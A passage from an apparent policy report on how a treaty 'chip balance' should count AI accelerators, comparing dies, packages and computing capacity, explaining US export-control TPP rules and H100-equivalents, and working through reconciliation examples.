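| 910Cs, 2025: SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | No |
| 910Bs, 2024: SemiAnalysis and the Financial Times | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | No |
| Trainium2: Epoch AI's old and new estimates | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | No |
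| Hoppers: Epoch AI and Nvidia | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | No |
| GB200 racks, 2025: old and new forecasts | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | No |
| Blackwells, 2025: JPMorgan's forecast and estimated sales | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 to 1.7, or 0.75 to 0.87 | Impossible to tell |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2026: JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley | 1.4 | 1 or 2 | 1.4 or 0.7 | Impossible to tell |
| Blackwells, late 2024: 450,000 made, about 270,000 from revenue | 1.7 | 1 or 2 | 1.7 or 0.8 | Impossible to tell |
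| Blackwells: Epoch AI's cost model and sales model | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 to 1.7, or 0.75 to 0.83 | Impossible to tell |
| Amazon chips, 2024: Omdia and Epoch AI's low estimate | 2.6 | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible to tell |

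## What a chip balance must standardise

A chip balance combines declarations from wafer plants, packaging companies, sellers and owners, who all have reasons to count different things. Its designers have to choose one unit and set rules for converting everything else to it. The package is the best choice, but the balance also needs an account of unpackaged dies and a column for computing capacity.

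### Five units compared

The item counted in a chip balance should meet four requirements, though no unit meets them all. An inspector should be able to count it, and it should keep its identity through assembly and resale. Analysts should be able to convert it to the wafers, memory and packaging used to make it. The count should also track computing capability, since that is the main reason governments care about accelerators.

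| Unit | Can an inspector count it? | Does it survive assembly and resale? | Does it convert to production inputs? | Does it track capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Only before packaging | No, it disappears into a package | Yes, directly to logic wafers | Roughly, within one maker's range |
| Package | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a product table | Only within one product |
| Module | Yes | Not always | Only through its packages | No |
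| Logical device | Only in software | No, settings change it | No | No |
| Computing capacity | No, but a laboratory can test samples | Yes, if the rating method stays fixed | No | Better than the others |

Counting in dies matches the wafer plant's own records, but once dies are in a package, an inspector can't see how many there are without taking it apart. The number of dies per package then has to come from the product's specification, so the die count is the package count multiplied by a constant.

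Modules are easy to see and count, but a reseller can split a server into boards, and a repairer can move a package from one board to another. Sellers also disagree about whether a GB300 superchip has two packages or four.

Packages are also hard to inspect in a liquid-cooled rack because metal cooling plates cover them. An inspector may have to read their serial numbers through management software and open a sample of trays to check them.

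### How US export controls measure a chip

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the main measure of computing rate in US export controls. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit

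MacTOPS is the peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

An H100 can do 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, which its datasheet lists as 989 trillion operations. Its total processing performance (TPP) is the datasheet figure, in trillions, times the bit length, so 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. The strictest US controls cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

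The rate has to be for dense calculations, which don't skip zeros. Nvidia's higher advertised rate for the H100 assumes half the numbers are zeros, and using it would double the TPP to 31,664.

If a chip has different TPPs at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second with 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 40,000, and at 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000. The B300's TPP is therefore 60,000.

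For less powerful chips, the controls also use performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. It includes input/output dies made that way, even though they don't count as compute dies, but excludes memory dies.

Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its 814 mm² die gives it a density of 2.9. One part of the lower-tier control starts at a TPP of 2,400, and another starts at a density of 3.2, so the H20 falls just below both.

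Suppose a company put two H20 dies in one package. The density would still be 2.9, because the TPP and the area would both double. But the package's TPP would be 4,736, which is high enough at that density for the lower-tier control to apply, even though neither die would be controlled on its own.

### Does "integrated circuit" mean a die or a package?

US export controls apply to "integrated circuits", a term that can mean either a die or a package. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "monolithic integrated circuit" as one formed on a single piece of semiconductor, "a so-called 'chip'", and a "multichip integrated circuit" as two or more of these bonded to a common substrate. An H100's compute die fits the first definition, and a whole B200 package fits the second. The Bureau therefore uses "chip" to mean a die, while Google, Amazon and Huawei use it to mean a package.

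The performance limits make sense only for packages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider exports to China case by case if a product's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives AMD's MI325X as an example. That package has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, but each of its eight compute dies has only about 2,600, so officials must have chosen 21,000 with the whole package in mind.

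Applying the limits to each die would also allow a much faster product, the B200. On an HGX board, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, which exceed both limits. Each of its two dies has half that, a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and would be under both limits.

The wording is still inconsistent. A note on connection speeds in the same 2026 rule excludes links to "other ICs on the same package", so in that note one package can contain several integrated circuits. The 2025 rule refers both to an "integrated circuit die" and to the "final packaged IC". A treaty that borrowed the term "integrated circuit" without defining it would have the same ambiguity.

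The ambiguity could affect official statistics. Under the 2025 rule, some chip designers have to give information to the plants that make their wafers, and the plants report it to the US government every quarter. The reports include the "quantity of the integrated circuits" that the plant sold to the designer. For the same silicon, a plant that sells unpackaged dies could report 2 million circuits, while a plant that also packages the dies in pairs could report 1 million.

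The 2025 rule does address the difference between a die and a package. The Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that a customer could order dies that each seemed too small to need a licence, then have another company combine them into a package above the limit. The rule therefore requires wafer plants and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have approved evidence that it isn't. One kind of evidence is that the advanced logic dies in the final package have fewer than 30 billion transistors in total. In November 2026 the government narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

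### Volume limits in TPP

The January 2026 rule also caps a company's total exports of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The rule's preamble describes this as a share of the "total product shipped", while the legal text uses a share of aggregate TPP. The two should give the same result, because the legal text defines a product by its specifications, so every unit has the same TPP.

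A limit that caps exports at half of US shipments works only if both figures use the same unit. If AMD had shipped 100,000 MI325Xs to US customers, it could export 50,000. But if someone took the US figure from an inventory that counted each of the MI325X's eight compute dies as a GPU, that figure would be 800,000 and the limit would appear to be 400,000. Stating the limit in TPP wouldn't prevent this error if the person then multiplied 800,000 by the TPP of a whole package.

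The rule doesn't set a fixed number of chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, puts the limit at 900,000 H200-equivalents, which would imply US shipments of 1.8 million. This is a rough guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales by country.

Applicants for US licences must also give the total TPP of each export item, which they calculate by adding up the TPP of its integrated circuits, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. An HGX board with eight B200 packages, at 36,000 each, has a total of 288,000. Counting 36,000 for each of the board's 16 dies instead would double the total to 576,000.

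The same application rules mention countries with a TPP allocation, a limit on the total computing capacity that companies can export there. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced these allocations in its January 2025 AI Diffusion rule. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce certain new requirements from that rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The allocations are therefore better evidence of how a government might write a capacity limit than of the limits exporters face today.

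Other controls apply to the use of chips rather than their number. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centre is outside China. A chip balance should not record such rentals as transfers, because the accelerators stay in the owner's stock.

### H100-equivalents

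An H100-equivalent is easier to picture than a TPP figure, but its value depends on how the analyst compares the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so 1 million Ironwoods are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio is per package, and JAX counts each Ironwood package as two devices, so applying it to 2 million JAX devices would double the total to 4.6 million.

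Epoch AI uses 8-bit numbers because it believes they are now widely used to run models and, at major AI companies, to train them. The choice makes little difference to how most chips compare, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. The B300 is an exception because Nvidia made it especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The rates in the table are in trillions of operations per second, except for TPP.

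| Basis of comparison | H100 | B300 | H100-equivalents per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit, dense (Epoch AI's method) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Highest TPP | 15,824 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| 8-bit, assuming zeros for the B300 only | 1,979 | 10,000 | 5.1 |
| Each chip's fastest format, dense | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 |

One million B300s could therefore be 2.5 million, 3.8 million or 7.6 million H100-equivalents, even if everyone agrees on the number of packages. The 5.1 figure is a mistake because it comes from comparing a rate that assumes zeros with one that doesn't. The mistake is easy to make because Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 for the H100 both as the dense 8-bit rate and as the 16-bit rate that assumes zeros.

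The 7.6 figure could be a fair comparison for someone who runs models in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support, but it would exaggerate the B300's advantage in 8-bit training. An H100-equivalent figure should always come with the number format, whether the throughput is dense or sparse, and the package count used to calculate it.

Even a well-defined figure measures only a chip's specified performance, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. Memory and network connections, for example, affect how much of the peak rate a program can use.

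### A treaty threshold of 16 H100-equivalents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, have proposed a treaty that would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824.

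The threshold is meant to make large training runs impractical outside those facilities. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s at their full theoretical 16-bit speed would need two years to do that many. With 8-bit numbers they would need one year, because the draft counts total operations in whatever format the developer uses if that total is higher than the 16-bit equivalent.

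The two definitions of an H100-equivalent agree for the H100 but not for the B300, which counts as 2.5 by its 16-bit rate and 3.8 by its highest TPP. The draft's formula for TPP doesn't specify which number format to use. But the draft has a separate memory limit, which requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, regardless of its speed.

| Product | Packages needed to exceed the limit by 16-bit rate | By highest TPP | By memory |
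|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| B300 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Five B300 packages would exceed the memory limit however computing speed is defined. The limit would also be much stricter for the H200 than for the H100, although the two have the same rated speed. An owner could keep a server with eight H200s outside a declared facility, but not one with eight B300s.

The draft uses 15,824 for both the TPP of one H100 (989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits) and the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 times 16 chips). The TPP of 16 H100s is 253,184. Anyone who mistook 15,824 for the TPP limit would require monitoring for clusters with just over one H100.

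Scher and colleagues also propose a register of clusters, which countries would submit within 120 days and update at least every 90 days. It would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The draft defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits" and leaves a more precise definition for an annex. Without that definition, a country could list an NVL72 rack as 72 chips or 144. The rack's computing capacity would be the same, but two inspectors checking it against the register could disagree about whether half the chips were missing.

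### Why dies need their own account

The main account should count packages because buyers receive them, US performance limits apply to them, and inspectors can identify them by serial number. Customs offices also record a loose package as one item. But an account that begins with finished packages would miss everything that happens to dies earlier.

Huawei's Ascend dies from TSMC are the clearest example of why dies need a separate account, because many of them became accelerators only later. An account of packages alone would show no accelerators when the dies left the wafer plant, and later more than a million with no recorded source. With a die account, inspectors could follow the dies to the packaging company and ask about those still in storage.

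High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs similar treatment, since companies can stockpile it before they have dies to use it with. US controls on HBM cover loose stacks, but not stacks inside a package whose main job is processing. A chip balance should likewise remove stacks from the memory account once they are part of a finished package.

The compiler should calculate the capacity column from the package counts and a table of chip specifications. Owners should not declare it. If they did, one might use Epoch AI's method and another TPP, and nobody could correct the total without going back to the package counts.

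A balance that recorded only capacity could also hide missing hardware. If a stock of 2,000 B300s disappeared and 5,000 undeclared H100s replaced it, the total would stay at 5,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method.

Capacity is still the better unit for legal limits. A limit of 1 million packages would encourage makers to put more dies into each one. The same limit would have allowed about twice as much computing power with Nvidia's original four-die Rubin Ultra as with the standard Rubin.

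### Wafer-scale chips, single-die variants and redesigns

Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 seems to be a problem for any system that counts packages, because it counts the same as an H100. Counting dies wouldn't help, because the WSE-3 is also a single die. The balance should enter it as one accelerator with one compute die and no HBM, and record the difference in the capacity column. A single WSE-3 probably exceeds a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which is another reason not to set such thresholds in packages.

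Variants of one product are a more ordinary source of error. Nvidia once seemed to be planning a single-die B300 alongside the two-die version. If a packaging company made 100,000 single-die B300s and the balance recorded them as the standard version, it would show 200,000 dies used instead of 100,000. Inspectors would then find 100,000 more dies in storage than the balance showed. Giving each part number its own conversion factor, even when products share a name, would prevent this error.

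A maker can also move dies from one product to another after the wafer plant has finished them. Converting the count of Rubin dies into packages at that stage would have meant guessing whether Rubin Ultra would use four dies or two. The balance should therefore count dies until the packaging company records what it made. If Nvidia changes its plans before then, analysts have to revise their forecasts but not the balance.

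The strongest reason for doubt is that all these conversions depend on information from the makers. An inspector can count packages but normally has to trust Nvidia about how many dies each one contains. Treaty inspectors could check this independently by taking apart a few samples of each new product, as TechInsights did with the B200. The January 2026 export rule offers a similar model for checking capacity. It requires an independent US laboratory to check chips' performance before export and allows the laboratory to test a sample from each batch.

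### Rules to put in writing

The treaty could define an accelerator as one finished package containing at least one compute die, whatever its maker calls it. Under that rule, Google's TPU 8i Max is one accelerator even if Google counts it as two chips. The treaty would also have to define a compute die. Defining it as "a die that does most of the accelerator's matrix arithmetic" would exclude the input/output die in the TPU 8i, which does a little arithmetic, and the CPU dies in the MI300A.

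A product table should list the compute dies, HBM stacks, memory capacity and dense computing rates for every part number. The die count should include dies with some circuits switched off, but not the dummy silicon in an H100. Each value needs a date, and corrections should be new entries that leave the old ones in place. Otherwise the table could mix package and die counts, as Nvidia's edited October 2025 post does.

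The rules must also define when dies become a package, and the best choice is when the package passes its final test. Until then, the dies should stay in the die account, marked as in process. Different companies may carry out the two stages of CoWoS, and if each reported its output as packages, the balance would count the same dies twice. The final-test rule also works for a design with two interposers on one substrate, which would count as one accelerator instead of two.

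Packages that fail the test need a record, because someone could hide accelerators by labelling them "scrap". Scher and colleagues propose treating broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and banning the sale of salvaged parts without permission. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. That is reasonable for estimating how many chips companies have sold, but it would gradually make a chip balance's closing stock too high.

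A chip balance must not count repairs as production. A package that a company repairs and retests should keep its serial number and count once. If the maker sends a customer a replacement, the replacement counts as an addition, and the faulty package stays in the account of whoever has it until someone destroys it.

A chip balance should list modules, servers and racks only to show which packages they contain. An NVL72 rack contains 18 server trays, 36 superchips and 72 GPU packages. Adding these to the rack itself would give 127 items, but the rack holds 72 accelerators.

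Each package needs a permanent serial number, linked to the serial numbers of its board and rack. Software identifiers are not reliable enough for this. Where possible, the packaging company should also record which wafers the dies came from, so that inspectors can trace a package back to the die account.

Finally, every declaration has to state its unit. "1,440 GPUs" is not enough. A full entry for 20 racks of B300s might look like this:

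| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner, site and date | Company name, data-centre address, 31 December 2026 |
| Product | B300, with Nvidia's part number |
| Quantity and unit | 1,440 packages |
| Compute dies per package | 2 |
| HBM stacks per package | 8 |
| Containers | 20 NVL72 racks |
| Condition | 1,430 working, 10 broken and awaiting destruction |
| Identifiers | 1,440 package serial numbers, each linked to a board and a rack |
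| Change since the last declaration | 720 packages received, with the seller's name and the transfer date |
| Capacity | Left blank for the compiler |

Several of these fields repeat information the compiler could look up, such as the dies per package, but the repetition helps catch errors. If an owner enters 1,440 packages in 10 racks, or one die per package for a B300, the compiler can see at once that someone has confused the units.

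### A worked balance

Suppose a wafer plant produces 2.1 million good dies for the B300, starting with no stock. By the end of the year, 50,000 are still unpackaged. The packaging company has assembled the rest into 1,025,000 packages, of which 25,000 failed the final test and were scrapped. The other 1 million are finished accelerators.

| Where the dies went | Reported as | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|
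| Unpackaged | 50,000 dies | 50,000 |
| Scrapped | 25,000 packages | 50,000 |
| Finished | 1,000,000 packages | 2,000,000 |
| Total | | 2,100,000 |
| Good dies produced | 2,100,000 dies | 2,100,000 |
| Difference | | 0 |

The account balances exactly. Adding the reported numbers without converting them to the same unit would give 1,075,000, because the first figure is in dies and the others are in packages. An inspector who compared that total with 2.1 million would think about half the dies were missing.

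Now suppose the maker sells all 1 million accelerators but, like Huang in October 2025, counts each die as a GPU. It declares sales of 2 million "GPUs".

| Package account | Sales read as dies | Sales read as packages |
|---|---|---|
| Finished packages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Packages sold | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Sales above production | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If the compiler mistakes the GPUs for packages, the account shows 1 million more accelerators than known factories made, enough to fill almost 14,000 NVL72 racks. Inspectors might conclude that the company had a secret packaging plant, when the compiler had only used the wrong unit.

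They could find the mistake by checking the memory account, because the 1,025,000 assembled packages used 8.2 million HBM stacks, but 2 million finished B300s would have needed at least 16 million. The die account would also help, since the 50,000 unpackaged dies could make only 25,000 more accelerators.

The error can also go the other way. If the buyers correctly declare 1 million packages but the compiler thinks they are counting dies, the balance will show them holding only 500,000 accelerators. The other 500,000 will seem to be missing, perhaps diverted to a country under export controls.

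Mistakes this large are easy to notice, but a smaller one could hide a real loss. Suppose smugglers take 100,000 of the 1 million accelerators produced, leaving legitimate buyers with 900,000. One of those buyers has 100,000 packages but declares 200,000 GPUs because its software lists each die separately. The other buyers correctly declare 800,000. The declarations total 1 million, which matches production, so the balance closes even though 100,000 accelerators are missing.
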